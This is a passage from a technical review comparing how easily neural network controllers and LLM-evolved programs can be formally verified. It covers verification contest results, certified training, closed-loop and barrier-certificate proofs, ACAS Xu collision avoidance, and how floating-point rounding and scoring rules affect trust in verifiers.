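The 2026 contest also widened the range of properties. A new query format, VNN-LIB 2.0, allows more than one network per query, and two new benchmarks use it on ACAS Xu. Ladner and colleagues don't describe either benchmark, but judging by their names, the first seems to compare pairs of equivalent networks and the second to check monotonicity. α,β-CROWN proved 46 queries and refuted 4 in the first, and refuted all 50 in the second. Those 50 counterexamples are not necessarily faults, because an aircraft's turn advice has no particular reason to be monotonic. The results show that verifiers can now answer such questions about networks of this size.

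### Why the parameter count misleads

The largest network in the contest is VGGNet-16, an image classifier with 138 million parameters and about 150,000 inputs. α,β-CROWN proved all 18 of its properties. VGGNet-16 has half a million times as many parameters as LSNC-ReLU, where most tools proved no properties.

The two benchmarks test very different properties. Each VGGNet-16 query starts from one photograph, and the verifier has to prove that the classification stays the same under small changes to between one and all of its pixels. This property is local, because it covers only a tiny region around one input. The camera benchmark MetaRoom is an extreme case, with networks of up to 7.4 million parameters but properties that cover camera movements of only about a hundredth of a millimetre.

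Local properties are easier to verify because most neurons don't switch between active and inactive within a small region. In the one-neuron network, if r lies between 8 and 10 and m between 0 and 5, then r − m is at least 3, so the neuron is active throughout the region and y = m. The verifier must consider both states of the neuron only if the region includes points on both sides of r = m. In a large network, a small enough region leaves few neurons that could be in either state, and the verifier can treat the rest as linear arithmetic, however many there are.

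SuperSimple, a deliberately basic contest entry from RWTH Aachen University, searches for counterexamples with gradients and then tries bound propagation with optimised slopes, but never splits. Its results therefore indicate how much splitting each benchmark needs. On malware classifiers with up to 1.5 million parameters, it proved 120 of the 121 properties that any tool proved. On ACAS Xu, with 13,000 parameters, it proved 54 of 139. On cersyve, whose networks have at most about 4,000 parameters, it proved none of the six. Across these three benchmarks, simple bounds did worse on smaller networks.

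The parameter count can also overstate a network's complexity. The largest TLL (two-level lattice) network has 67 million parameters, and its property covers the whole square in which both inputs lie between −2 and 2. But the network only takes minimums over groups of linear functions and then the maximum of the results. It has 64 linear functions of two inputs, which makes 192 coefficients plus a list of groups. The proposer had to spread these over fully connected layers so that ordinary verifiers could read the network, and most of the resulting weights are zero.

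### What a policy needs

A scheduler or a valve controller has to behave properly in every state it may reach, so the properties to verify should cover its whole operating range. Research on neural policies mostly verifies narrower properties. Marzari, Bartocci and Marchesini (2026), in *A Survey on the Verification of Reinforcement Learning Policies*, find that the most mature tools check one decision at a time, typically within a small neighbourhood of one state. In their example, a robot has an obstacle directly ahead, and the verifier proves that the robot doesn't choose "forward" under any sensor noise within a given limit.

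Such a proof doesn't cover an obstacle slightly to the left. It is much stronger than a test, because it covers a small box of inputs instead of a single point. As evidence about the whole policy, though, it has the same weakness as a test, because someone still has to choose the states and the policy may fail between them.

Covering the whole input range with small boxes is feasible only when there are few inputs. Suppose each input runs from 0 to 1 and each proof covers a range of 0.02. One input then needs 50 boxes, two need 2,500, and six need about 16 billion. The steel-mill controllers have ten inputs and would need about 10^17 boxes. At a million boxes per second, the six-input policy takes a little over four hours and the ten-input policy about 3,000 years. Branch and bound generally needs fewer boxes because it starts with one large box and divides it only where the bounds are too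 loose. But the number of boxes can still grow about this fast with the number of inputs if the policy comes close to violating the property over much of the input range.

Of the competition's benchmarks, cersyve comes closest to what verifying a policy requires, because its properties must hold everywhere in a bounded state space and each network includes both the controller and a model of the system it controls. LSNC-ReLU divides a region around the drone's resting point into random rings and checks stability on each. It replaces the equations of flight with a small network that approximates them so that ReLU verifiers can handle the problem, which means the proofs are about that approximation. ACAS Xu properties cover large parts of the input space but not all of it. Some NN4Sys queries similarly check a bound on the error over a whole list of input ranges.

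Verifiers in the contest have proved properties of trained controllers over a whole region for networks with up to about 4,000 parameters and six inputs, and over large regions for 13,000 parameters and five inputs. These sizes aren't a hard limit, because they reflect only the problems that people have proposed and that verifiers have solved within a few minutes per query. But they are a much better guide to what can be proved about a neural policy than the 138 million parameters of VGGNet-16. A control network of this size can have a practical use, as ACAS Xu shows, but the policies that researchers train for data centres often have far more than six inputs.

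Policies with memory are even harder to verify. A recurrent network carries a hidden state from one decision to the next, which adds inputs, often many. According to *Probabilistic Verification of Recurrent Neural Networks for Single and Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026), current methods cannot effectively verify such policies. One approach turns the network into a finite list of states and transitions, but the list grows exponentially with the size of the hidden state. Another works backwards from the unsafe states, but the environment must be fully known and have no randomness.

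When engineers can't prove a property over the whole region, they can settle for a weaker result. Marzari and colleagues describe methods that bound the probability of an unsafe action within a region. Other methods map the parts of the input space where the policy violates the property. These seem especially useful for a scheduler, because an engineer could switch to a simple hand-written rule in those parts.

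### Training a network to be verifiable

All of this assumes that the verifier receives a finished network. The main reply to the size problem is to make verification easier during training, since two networks can compute the same thing and differ greatly in how hard they are to verify. The smaller of r and m is also equal to

y = m − ReLU(m − r)

With the same input ranges as before, m − r lies between −10 and 5, the neuron's output between 0 and 5, and y between −5 and 5. We can therefore prove that y never exceeds 5 using plain intervals, without slopes or splits. The first network computed the same rule, but its interval was twice as wide and the proof failed.

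A network can also be made harder to verify without changing what it computes. Relusplitter does this by replacing neurons that never switch within the region with ones that do. One benchmark in the competition mixes such networks with their originals. α,β-CROWN proved all 96 of its true properties, while SuperSimple proved only 28.

Ordinary training does not favour the version that is easier to verify, because both versions make the same decisions and therefore earn the same reward. Certified training favours it by including the computed bounds in the quantity that training minimises. For image classifiers, it usually penalises the worst score that the correct label could receive within a small region around each training image. A policy trained by reinforcement learning has no correct labels, so *BernBRS* (2026) adds a penalty on the width of the interval of possible actions. Its test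 case is HalfCheetah, a simulated running robot often used as a benchmark in reinforcement learning. Too weak a penalty leaves the network hard to verify, while too strong a penalty presumably makes the robot run badly. The researchers needed nineteen trial runs to set the penalty's final weight and the learning rate.

A related method trains on the places where a proof would fail. *Learning Neural Network Controllers with Certified Robust Performance via Adversarial Training* (2026) trains a controller together with a function that certifies it, to make the required conditions hold over as large a region as possible. Training starts from a box of states and enlarges it until it stops growing. The verifier, α,β-CROWN, then searches for the largest region in which it can prove the conditions. The guarantee comes entirely from this last step, since training encourages the conditions without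 proving them. *Learning Certified Neural Network Controllers Using Contraction and Interval Analysis* (2026) builds bound propagation into training, partly because exact verification is difficult to scale to large state spaces and deeper networks.

The cersyve results may show how much such training can achieve. The benchmark contains two networks for each control task, one after initial training and one after fine-tuning. α,β-CROWN proved six and refuted six, as would be expected if every fine-tuned network passed and every other one failed, but the results don't identify which networks passed.

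Networks have an advantage over programs here because the width of an interval has a gradient, so training can reduce it a little at every step. The searches that produced the steel-mill controllers had nothing comparable. A search could include the verifier's verdict in the score, but the verdict alone would give the language model little indication of which change to make.

However, verifiable networks tend to perform worse. The clearest figures come from image classifiers trained to be verifiable, in another of the competition's benchmarks. One network, trained for robustness to changes of up to 2 steps on the 255-step colour scale, classifies 83.5% of unchanged test images correctly, and α,β-CROWN can certify its correct answer for 66.0%. When the same design is trained for changes of up to 8 steps, the figures fall to 57.2% and 35.5%. Controllers have far fewer inputs than image classifiers,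 so their performance may suffer less, but this would need to be measured for each task.

Training for verifiability doesn't guarantee quick proofs, either. With a limit of 1,000 seconds per image, α,β-CROWN ran out of time on 5% of 60,000 queries about these classifiers. The competition used 60 of the harder queries, including 18 that had already timed out, and its winner proved 27, refuted 11 and left 22 unsolved. With the same design and region size, a larger network was harder to verify. Widening the network for changes of up to 2 steps raised its ordinary accuracy from 83.5% to 85.4%, but it also raised the share of queries that timed out from 6.6% to 14.3% and lowered the share of images with a certified answer from 66.0% to 60.3%.

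## What happens when a program and a network do the same job?

The steel-mill programs and the aircraft networks do different jobs, so their results can't show whether code is easier to verify. A fair comparison gives a program and a network the same task and tries to prove the same property of each. The closest published attempts, from 2018 and 2019, both derive a simpler program from a trained network, and the program does better in both. Network verifiers have since improved so much that the timings are of little use today, but some of the other findings still hold.

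### A decision tree copied from a network

*Verifiable Reinforcement Learning via Policy Extraction* (Bastani, Pu and Solar-Lezama, 2018) presented VIPER, which turns a neural policy into a decision tree. The tree is a nest of "if" statements that each compare one input with a constant, and every path ends in an action. VIPER runs the current tree, records the states it reaches, and looks up what the network would do in each. It then trains a new tree on these examples and repeats. States where a wrong action would do more harm appear more often in the training data. On the Atari game Pong, this produced a tree of 769 nodes with a perfect score, while an older method without this weighting needed 7,967 nodes for the same score.

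The speed comparison also used Pong. It measured local robustness, meaning how far the inputs can move from a given state before the policy changes its action. Bastani and colleagues computed this distance at five random states, taking just under 3 seconds per state for the tree. On a network, Reluplex took 12, 136, 641 and 649 seconds for four of the states and had no answer for the fifth after an hour. The network VIPER had copied played from raw images, so Reluplex was run on a different one, whose size and score Bastani and colleagues don't report.

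Current tools are far faster than Reluplex and work best on properties like robustness around a single state. Nobody seems to have repeated the Pong test with a current tool, so the size of the gap today is unknown.

A second experiment, which has held up better, used a toy version of Pong in which a wall replaces the opponent and five numbers describe the state. The network and a 31-node tree both earned the maximum reward over 50 games. Bastani and colleagues then tried to prove that the tree never misses the ball. The ball always returns within 40 steps, so they only had to show that the tree doesn't miss it during one round trip from any allowed start, because the same argument then covers the next trip. They wrote the 40 steps as one formula and gave it to Z3.

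Z3 found a start from which the tree can lose. When the ball begins near the edge of the screen, the paddle swings back and forth and may miss it. Bastani and colleagues added one node at the top of the tree, and Z3 then proved that the repaired tree never loses. Lengthening the paddle slightly also worked. Each run took less than 5 seconds.

The original network doesn't lose from the start where the tree lost, so the fault probably came from copying the network into a tree. Bastani and colleagues eventually obtained a guarantee for the tree, but they had no way to tell whether the network loses from some other start.

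Trees can also become too large to read. *Interpretable and Editable Programmatic Tree Policies for Reinforcement Learning* (2024) argues that people cannot work through VIPER's deep trees themselves. For HalfCheetah, a simulated running robot, VIPER's tree had 9,757 nodes and still scored 4% less than the network. Bastani and colleagues report no proof for that tree.

### Why a loop is harder than a single decision

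Toy Pong is an example of closed-loop verification, which covers the policy and its environment together over time. A smaller example shows where the difficulty comes from. Suppose a server room is x degrees above its target temperature, with negative x meaning that it is too cold. Without cooling, x grows by 20% a minute. The policy applies cooling u equal to half of x:

next x = 1.2x − u, where u = 0.5x

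Each minute therefore multiplies x by 0.7. A reachability tool computes a *reachable set*, which contains every state the system could be in after one step, and then starts the next step from that set. If x starts between −1 and 1, it lies between −0.03 and 0.03 after ten minutes.

Plain interval arithmetic puts u between −0.5 and 0.5 but does not track how u depends on x, so the next x appears to lie between −1.7 and 1.7. The error grows at every step, and after ten minutes the computed range is about ±200 degrees, which is valid but too wide to be useful.

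With code this simple, a tool can substitute 0.5x for u with no error. With a network, a verifier can usually prove only bounds, such as that u is always within 0.05 of 0.5x. Each step then adds an error of up to 0.05, but the loop also shrinks earlier errors by 30%, so the total never exceeds 0.05/0.3, or about 0.17 degrees. In a loop that doesn't shrink errors, the same 0.05 could accumulate to 25 degrees after 500 steps.

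Decision trees avoid this source of error. *VESPA* (2026) describes a method that cuts a box of states along the tree's thresholds, so that the tree takes only one action in each piece. The cuts are exact, but the number of pieces can multiply with each step. A 31-node tree has 16 leaves, so one box can become 16 pieces after one step and 256 after two. In practice the number is lower, because a small box usually touches only a few leaves.

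A *barrier certificate* can cover a run of any length, whereas reachable sets cover a fixed number of steps. It is a function E that is positive in every unsafe state, zero or negative in every starting state, and never increases from one step to the next. If being more than 2 degrees from the target is unsafe, E = x² − 4 works for the server room. E starts at −3 or below, and each step multiplies x² by 0.49, so E can never become positive.

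A *Lyapunov function* V is used to prove that a system makes progress toward its target, rather than that it stays safe. V is zero at the target, positive everywhere else, and decreases at every step. In the server room, V = x² falls by 51% each minute, so the temperature approaches the target. Li and colleagues explain how α,β-CROWN uses such a function to establish a *region of attraction*, a set of starting states from which the system always settles at its target. The tool checks that V decreases in every state where V is below a chosen level. The next state is then also below that level, so the same argument applies at every later step.

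### Programs that guard a network

Zhu, Magill and colleagues (2019), in *An Inductive Synthesis Framework for Verifiable Reinforcement Learning*, wanted safety proofs for runs of unlimited length. They say the network verifiers of the time were ineffective for this, although their tables contain no timings for those tools. They searched for a simple program that imitates the network and has a barrier certificate, instead of verifying the network itself.

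One of their tasks is to keep a pendulum upright. The network has two hidden layers, with 240 and 200 neurons, and about 49,000 weights and constants. For the loosest safety limit, the program that replaces it is one line:

push = −12.05 × angle − 5.87 × angular velocity

A solver then searches for a polynomial that serves as the certificate. If it finds none, the method shrinks the set of starting states until a proof succeeds, then adds another rule for the remaining states. The final program uses "if" statements to choose between its rules.

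Zhu and colleagues applied the method to 15 tasks and proved all 15 programs safe. The table shows five of them. The times include finding the program and proving it safe. The last two columns give the average number of steps the system takes to settle, so lower is better.

| Task | Neurons | Rules in the program | Time | Steps, network | Steps, program |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data-centre cooling | 440 | 1 | 168 s | 14.6 | 40.1 |
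| Pendulum, within 23° of upright | 440 | 3 | 1,107 s | 44.2 | 58.6 |
| Pole on a cart | 500 | 4 | 998 s | 681 | 1,913 |
| Self-driving car | 500 | 1 | 185 s | 146 | 514 |
| Platoon of eight cars | 1,200 | 1 | 1,217 s | 38.5 | 55.4 |

The program took longer to settle than the network on all 15 tasks, from about 3% longer for a motor to 3.5 times as long for the self-driving car. In data-centre cooling, the network never broke the temperature limit in 1,000 simulated runs, so an operator who switched to the program would gain a proof of safety but wait almost three times as long for stable temperatures.

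Zhu and colleagues therefore kept the network and used the program as a *shield*. Before each action, the shield predicts the next state. If that state lies inside the region covered by the certificate, the shield allows the network's action. Otherwise, the program chooses the action. On the pendulum task in the table, the network alone left the safe range in 60 of 1,000 runs. With the shield, it never left the range, and the program chose the action only 65 times. The network's figures in the table include the shield, which increased the running time by 2% to 21%.

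The guarantee applies to the combination of program and network, since a proof about the program doesn't cover the network it imitates. The programs also may not be easy to read. For example, the three-rule pendulum program chooses its first rule by checking the sign of a polynomial with 13 terms and coefficients as large as 17,533.

### Simple code doesn't simplify the physics

Although the one-line program is linear, a proof about the program and pendulum together has to deal with a sine, because gravity pulls on a tilted pendulum in proportion to the sine of its angle. Zhu and colleagues replaced terms like this with polynomials. Bastani and colleagues also used approximations when they verified a decision tree that balances a pole on a cart. Their safety proof took 1.5 seconds, but it treats the motion as linear and covers only ten steps.

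These proofs apply to the approximated system. The approximation can be very good near the upright position and worse further away. A cubic polynomial gives the sine of 30 degrees almost exactly, but for 90 degrees it gives 0.92 instead of 1. A proof for a network controller would need the same approximation, or a tool that can bound the sine directly.

A large number of state variables also makes both kinds of policy harder to verify. The platoon of eight cars has 16 variables, and its program is a single linear rule. Zhu and colleagues still needed 173 seconds to verify it with a certificate of degree 2 and 540 seconds with degree 4. They found no certificate of degree 8 within two hours. A low degree isn't always enough. For the pendulum, degree 2 failed within the same limit, while degree 4 took 23 seconds. When a rule is this short, most of the verification work is in describing how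 the cars or the pendulum move.

### What current tools prove about neural controllers

ARCH-COMP, an annual friendly competition, has a neural-controller category that measures closed-loop verification directly. *ARCH-COMP26 Category Report* (Sasaki, Wooding and colleagues, 2026) describes how four tools tackled twelve benchmarks. One tool, CROWN-Reach, extends α,β-CROWN to closed loops. The next table shows a selection.

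| Benchmark | Hidden neurons | State variables | Decisions in a run | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Car keeping its distance | 100 | 6 | 50 | Proved by all four tools, 0.1 to 3 s |
| Car driving to a target | 500 | 4 | 50 | Proved by three tools, 7 to 11 s |
| Quadrotor reaching a height | 192 | 12 | 50 | Proved by two tools, 33 s and 58 min |
| Robot avoiding an obstacle, ordinary training | 128 | 4 | 30 | Proved by two tools, 135 s and 412 s |
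| Same robot, robust training | 128 | 4 | 30 | Proved by all four tools, 2 to 33 s |
| Spacecraft docking | 512 | 4 | 40 | Unsolved |
| Pole on a cart | At most 1,000 | 4 | 500 | Proved only for a smaller set of starts, 227 s |

For every instance of ten benchmarks, at least one tool found a proof or a counterexample, if we accept a simplification in the aircraft benchmark described below. For example, three tools found a starting state from which the airplane controller breaks its limits. One of the four tools, immrax, treats the network as acting continuously instead of at fixed intervals, so its results apply to slightly different systems. On a pendulum benchmark, immrax found a violation, while the other three tools found a proof.

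No network in the competition has more than a thousand neurons or five hidden layers. The longest run lasts 40 seconds, and some sets of starting states are tiny. In a benchmark about turning a rigid body, for example, each of the six variables starts within a range of 0.01. The solved instances were essentially the same as in 2025, though some proofs became faster.

The two incomplete benchmarks show how errors build up. The cart-pole controller makes a decision every 0.02 seconds for 10 seconds, so the bounds have 500 chances to widen. The tool CORA proved the property only after each starting range was shrunk to 40% of its width, which leaves about 2.6% of the original volume. In the docking benchmark, simulations look stable, but CORA's reachable set grows out of control. The spacecraft's motion is linear here, and Sasaki and colleagues attribute this growth to the nonlinear safety limit,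 which ties the permitted speed to the distance and which a program would also have to meet.

CORA took 227 seconds to verify a cart-pole network, and Z3 took 1.5 seconds to verify a cart-pole tree. Comparing these times tells us very little about trees and networks because the proofs cover different problems. The tree's proof covers a linear model for ten steps, while the network's covers a nonlinear model for 500 and also requires the pole to settle almost exactly upright.

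The robot benchmark is more useful because its two networks have the same layers and task and differ only in training. One was trained on sets of possible states and the other on single points. CORA verified the set-trained network in 2.3 seconds and the ordinary one in 412, about 180 times longer. On Atari Pong, the largest gap between network and tree among completed runs was about 220 times. The training method can therefore affect verification time roughly as much as the choice between network and tree did in 2018.

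### Stability proofs for networks

The strongest evidence against the older studies comes from proving stability. Bastani and colleagues proved in 3.9 seconds that a three-node tree keeps a pole stable for all starts within 0.03 of the upright position in each variable. The only method they knew of that would work for a network enumerates small regions. It ran for more than ten minutes and covered only 10^−15 of the volume.

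The tree's proof was easier than the gap between the tree and the networks suggests. The proved region lies entirely inside one leaf of the tree, where the policy is a single linear formula, so the proof would have been much the same without the tree's only "if".

Neural controllers now have stability proofs too, including the 68 that α,β-CROWN found for the small drone in the 2026 verification competition. The drone has six state variables, two more than the pole on a cart.

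The claim that only enumeration can establish a network's stability is therefore out of date. But the drone networks have 275 parameters, while the pendulum network that Zhu and colleagues declined to verify has about 49,000, so the newer results don't show that current tools could verify the pendulum network over unlimited time. Researchers who want such proofs often train the controller and its certificate together, which a later section covers.

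### Aircraft collision avoidance

The collision-avoidance system ACAS X is the best industrial example because researchers have verified both its rule-based design and neural versions of it. The US Federal Aviation Administration develops the system, which advises pilots to climb or descend when another aircraft comes too close. ACAS Xu is the version for unmanned aircraft. According to *Generating Probabilistic Safety Guarantees for Neural Network Controllers* (2021), a network can replace the system's lookup table using a thousandth of the storage and perform comparably in simulation.

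*Refactoring-as-Propositions* (2026) restates a safety theorem about the rule-based design. In simplified notation, with L for the safety test on an advisory, it reads:

(safe start and L) → [((new advisory; test L) or keep the old one; accelerate; fly)*] no collision

The star means any number of rounds. In each round, the system either issues a new advisory that passes the test or keeps the old one, and then the aircraft move. An advisory passes if following it, with no further advisories, keeps the aircraft far enough apart. The theorem is that a flight with a safe start never ends in a collision, however many rounds it lasts. The theorem also relies on assumptions, such as how quickly the pilot reacts.

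The theorem applies to any source of advisories. Under its assumptions, a table, a short program or a network is safe if every advisory it gives passes the test. The theorem alone doesn't prove that the real table is safe, because someone still has to check that the table's advisories pass.

*Provably Safe Neural Network Controllers via Differential Dynamic Logic* (2024) uses a theorem of this kind to verify networks. In the server room, if x is between −2 and 2, any cooling within 0.6 of 0.5x keeps it there, because 0.7 × 2 + 0.6 = 2. Once someone has proved this, a verifier only has to show that the network's cooling always stays within 0.6 of 0.5x. It can check this for single decisions, without following the system through time.

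The networks in that study give vertical advice that depends on the previous advisory. When the previous advisory was "do not climb" or "do not descend", the verifier proved the network's advice safe for flights of any length, in 21 and 17 minutes respectively. When it was an instruction to climb at 1,500 feet per minute or more, the verifier found an unsafe case in which the network orders a descent.

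Proofs that cover the aircraft's movements over time have also had mixed results. Julian and Kochenderfer (2019), in *Guaranteeing Safety for Neural Network-Based Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems*, bounded the networks' outputs with Reluplex and a similar tool, then computed all the ways an encounter could develop. They proved that networks inspired by ACAS X can be safe if the aircraft's movements stay within certain limits. With looser limits, unsafe encounters became possible.

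The ACAS Xu networks allow collisions, even though many verifiers have proved properties of them. Bak and Tran (2022), in *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe*, point out that most earlier work checked single decisions and not whether the aircraft collide. Their method rounds the aircraft's state to a grid, so the network gives one answer per grid cell, and works backwards from collisions to see whether a safe start could lead to one. When a proof failed, they made the grid finer, until they found collisions that also happen without rounding. These collisions show that a long list of proved properties can leave out the most important one, that the aircraft don't collide, though they don't prove that the original table, which the networks compress, would have avoided them.

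ARCH-COMP includes a vertical version with nine small networks, each with five hidden layers of 20 neurons. The other aircraft starts 129 to 133 feet below, and the vertical gap must stay above 100 feet for ten seconds. The specification lets the pilot choose between several accelerations, but the tools checked one fixed rule for choosing at a time. For an initial descent of 19.5 feet per second, CORA and CROWN-Reach proved that the gap stays above 100 feet even if the pilot always chooses the acceleration that brings the aircraft closer together. At 22.5 feet per second, they proved this for the middle acceleration but found a violation for the one that brings the aircraft closer. At 25.5 and 28.5 feet per second, they found violations for both.

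No program or network could pass the tests with the two fastest descents, so those tests can't be used to judge the networks. The benchmark limits acceleration to a third of gravity, or about 10.7 feet per second squared. Suppose the gap is 129 feet, the aircraft is descending at 28.5 feet per second, and the pilot immediately pulls up at that limit. The gap shrinks to about 106 feet after one second and 93 after two. Even from 133 feet, it shrinks to 97. At 25.5 feet per second, a gap of 129 feet shrinks to 99.5. Anyone who compares programs with networks should first remove the starts from which every policy fails.

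### The comparison that nobody has published

No published study appears to verify an LLM-evolved program and a neural policy on the same task against the same property. Existing studies mostly compare performance and readability. *Code Evolution for Control* (2026) compares evolved programs with neural policies on LunarLander, a simple spacecraft-landing game. It claims that the opacity of networks "precludes formal verification", which the proofs above contradict. *Multimodal LLM-assisted Evolutionary Search for Programmatic Control Policies* (Hu, Tong and colleagues, 2025) reports that its evolved programs perform about as well as PPO, a standard way of training neural policies, on two control tasks, and describes the approach as promising for verifiable control.

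The steel-mill study includes no neural policy. In a revised account of the study, *From Language Models to Control Policies*, Siboni, Kiamousavi and colleagues (2026) say this is because programs and networks need different search budgets and because their audit doesn't apply to networks. The second reason is only partly right, because the three safety proofs rest on the simulator's mask of allowed cuts and would also hold for a network restricted by that mask.

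A controlled comparison would have to hold task performance fixed. A controller that never acts is often easy to prove safe, and the slower programs of Zhu and colleagues show that a proof can come with worse performance. Researchers could produce many programs and networks with a range of scores and compare how many of each they can verify at each score. A single pair isn't enough, since two networks of the same design differed by a factor of 180 in the robot benchmark.

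Both policies would also need the same observations, actions, starting states, model of the environment and surrounding filters. Each should have a verifier suited to it, and the verifiers should get equal time. Bastani and colleagues, like Zhu and colleagues, designed their programs to be verifiable but trained their networks only to perform well. A fairer test would either optimise both policies for verification, using restricted code for the program and robust training for the network, or optimise neither for it.

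Job-shop scheduling, which assigns the steps of many jobs to machines, would be a good first task for comparing programs with networks. *Scheduling That Speaks* (Hu, Zhang and Baier, 2026) presents short scheduling programs that a local search finds without a language model. Each program reads five numbers, such as the share of machines that are free, and chooses one of five standard rules, such as "shortest task first". One program has just two conditions and three possible outcomes. A network with the same five inputs would have as many inputs as the ACAS Xu networks, which current verification tools can handle. A language model could evolve a third set of policies for the same task.

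The experiment would still mix two differences, the policy's form and how it was produced, because a language model writes the program while gradient training produces the network. *Weight-Space Programming of Policies and Their Verification via Model Checking* (2026) suggests a way to separate them. In its method, a language model writes a network's weights directly and repairs them using feedback from a model checker, which here computes the probability of an outcome in a model of the environment. If the same language model wrote both the code and the weights, any remaining difference in how hard they are to verify would be easier to attribute to the policy's form.

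## How far can a verifier's answer be trusted?

Verifiers are programs too, usually much longer than the policies they check, and they have bugs. The translator in the steel-mill audit produced dozens of false proofs before its makers repaired it. Even a correct verifier proves things only about a mathematical description of the policy, and the computer may run something slightly different. The *trusted base* of a proof is everything that has to work for its conclusion to hold on the real machine.

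### The trusted base on each side

Suppose an engineer has a proof that a valve never opens past 80%, which is a limit on a single decision. The table lists what the engineer is relying on.

| Step | Evolved program | Neural policy |
|---|---|---|
| Reading the policy | Parser for Python or C | Export from the training software to a standard file |
| Reading the property | Parser for the assertion or script | Parser for the property file |
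| Turning the policy into mathematics | Translator for branches, loops, arrays and function calls | Rules for each type of layer |
| Settling the question | SMT solver | Bound propagation and branch and bound, sometimes with a commercial optimiser |
| Running the policy | Compiler or interpreter, and processor | Inference library, and often a graphics processor |

Translation is the riskier step for programs, because ordinary languages have many features and their definitions leave room for interpretation. Beyer and Strejček (2026), in *Evaluating Software Verifiers for C, Java, and SV-LIB (Report on SV-COMP 2026)*, describe clear formal semantics as "painfully missing" for C and Java. A network file lists a small set of standard operations, so there are fewer chances for translation errors.

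VNN-COMP, the contest for neural network verifiers, long used a property file format that had no standard parser. Each team wrote its own parser, and according to Ladner and colleagues, the tools accepted slightly different syntax. The version of the format released in 2026 has a formal grammar and ready-made parsers.

Networks have a bigger problem in the last row of the table, because of rounding.

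### Exact numbers and machine numbers

Many proofs are about exact numbers, while computers round. Borg's score, for example, is always below −2 in exact arithmetic. But if a task would take up only 10^−17 of a machine's free processor capacity and of its free memory, 64-bit arithmetic loses both shares when it adds them to 1, and the score is exactly −2. No real task is that small, so this failure is harmless. The next one could matter:

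```
if 0.1 + 0.2 + 0.3 > 0.6:
```

A solver that uses exact numbers proves that the code under `if 0.1 + 0.2 + 0.3 > 0.6:` never runs. Python runs it every time, because its floating-point sum is 0.6000000000000001. If the line adds 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1 in that order, Python's sum is 0.6 and the code never runs.

A short program normally adds numbers in the order given in its code, unless it calls a numerical library or the compiler is set to reorder arithmetic for speed. Some verifiers, including CBMC, can model the machine's rounding bit by bit, so their proofs cover the arithmetic that the machine runs. Modeling the rounding is slower than reasoning about exact numbers, but it is often feasible for half a page of code.

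In a network, one neuron may add hundreds of products. The inference library chooses the order, which can depend on the hardware, on how many inputs it processes together and sometimes on chance. The effect isn't always tiny. Consider this sum in 32-bit arithmetic:

16,777,216 + 1 − 16,777,216

The exact value of 16,777,216 + 1 − 16,777,216 is 1. Working from left to right, 32-bit floating-point arithmetic gives 0, because it can't represent 16,777,217 and rounds it down to 16,777,216. It gives 1 if the subtraction is done first, and 64-bit floating-point arithmetic gives 1 in either order.

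Well-designed verifiers round lower bounds down and upper bounds up to account for their own rounding errors. This guarantees that the range contains the exact answer, but not that it contains the answer the deployed network computes. In the example, a verifier that subtracts first gets a range from 1 to 1, while the deployed network may return 0. *No Soundness in the Real World* (Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity, 2025) proves that the range can miss the deployed network's answer under every standard rounding mode if the network may add in any order. If the order is fixed and the verifier uses the same order, precision and rounding, simple interval bounds will contain the network's answer.

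According to Szász and colleagues, Jia and Rinard showed in 2021 that an attacker can mislead a verifier when it uses a different numerical precision from the deployed network. In the same year, Zombori and colleagues exploited numerical errors in the verifier's optimiser.

Szász and colleagues built digit-recognition networks whose behaviour depends on numerical precision or the order of additions. A network classified 98.11% of test images correctly in some settings and 0.11% in others. For one network on a graphics processor, processing images one at a time instead of ten at a time caused the drop. They tested ten configurations of eight verifiers on four such networks, and every configuration missed the hidden behaviour in at least two of the networks.

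These networks were sabotaged, so the result doesn't show that verified networks often misbehave. It matters most to a company that relies on a proof about a network from someone it doesn't trust. An evolved program could contain the same kind of trick, but in half a page of code a reviewer might well question a line that compares 0.1 + 0.2 + 0.3 with 0.6.

For an honestly trained network, rounding matters mainly when an output comes close to its limit. An engineer can prove a stricter limit, such as 79.9% for the valve, if the rounding error is known to be smaller than the margin. Another option is fixed-point arithmetic, which has a bounded rounding error. Research continues on proofs about the network as it runs, for example in *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution* (2026).

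### When is a counterexample valid?

Rounding also makes it harder to judge a claimed violation. For example, the one-neuron network that returns the smaller of r and m never outputs more than 5 if m is at most 5. Earlier editions of VNN-COMP accepted counterexamples that broke the stated constraints by less than a fixed tolerance. With a tolerance of 0.0001, a tool could have submitted r = 10 and m = 5.00005 as a counterexample to this true property. The contest could then have accepted both this counterexample and another tool's correct proof.

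The organisers tightened the rules in 2026, and a counterexample's input must now satisfy the specification exactly. They run the network on that input with a fixed version of a standard inference library on a processor, and ignore the output the tool reported. If the computed output breaks the property exactly, the counterexample is correct.

If a tool reports a violation but the reference computation falls short of one by no more than 0.0001, the result goes into a separate class. Suppose the valve must stay below 80 and the reference computation gives 79.99995. The tool that reported the violation gets full points, since its own arithmetic may have given a slightly higher number. But the organisers don't use the result to penalise a tool that proved the property. Ladner and colleagues call this a compromise, because the reference computation also rounds and a borderline case could come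 out differently on other hardware.

### What the penalties achieve

SV-COMP is the equivalent contest for software verifiers, with 38,133 tasks in C and Java in 2026. A verifier earns 2 points for a correct proof and 1 for a correctly reported violation, but loses 32 for a false proof and 16 for a false alarm.

These penalties are less severe than they look. A false proof cancels the points from 16 correct ones in SV-COMP, and a wrong answer in VNN-COMP loses 150 points, which is what 15 correct answers earn. On average, a tool therefore gains points from any claim of proof that is more than about 94% likely to be true, well short of the certainty people expect of a proof.

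SobolBox, an entry in the VNN-COMP verification contest, samples a network's inputs, searches for extreme outputs, and reports a property as proved if the outputs it found stay within the limit. This is a test rather than a proof, and its developer describes the results as "high-confidence but unsound". The contest still credited it with 204 proofs, including 115 on the ACAS Xu aircraft networks, and recorded only two wrong results.

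The two contests also detect wrong answers differently. Every SV-COMP task comes with an expected result. In VNN-COMP the right answer is usually unknown, so a false proof normally goes unnoticed unless another tool finds a valid counterexample. On one benchmark of image classifiers, ACT, which came tenth in the contest overall, reported proofs for all 200 properties, while the overall winner, α,β-CROWN, reported 123. ACT may have a better method for these networks, or it may have a bug. The benchmark's designers had removed most cases with known counterexamples, and they warn that the benchmark may not expose unsound verifiers.

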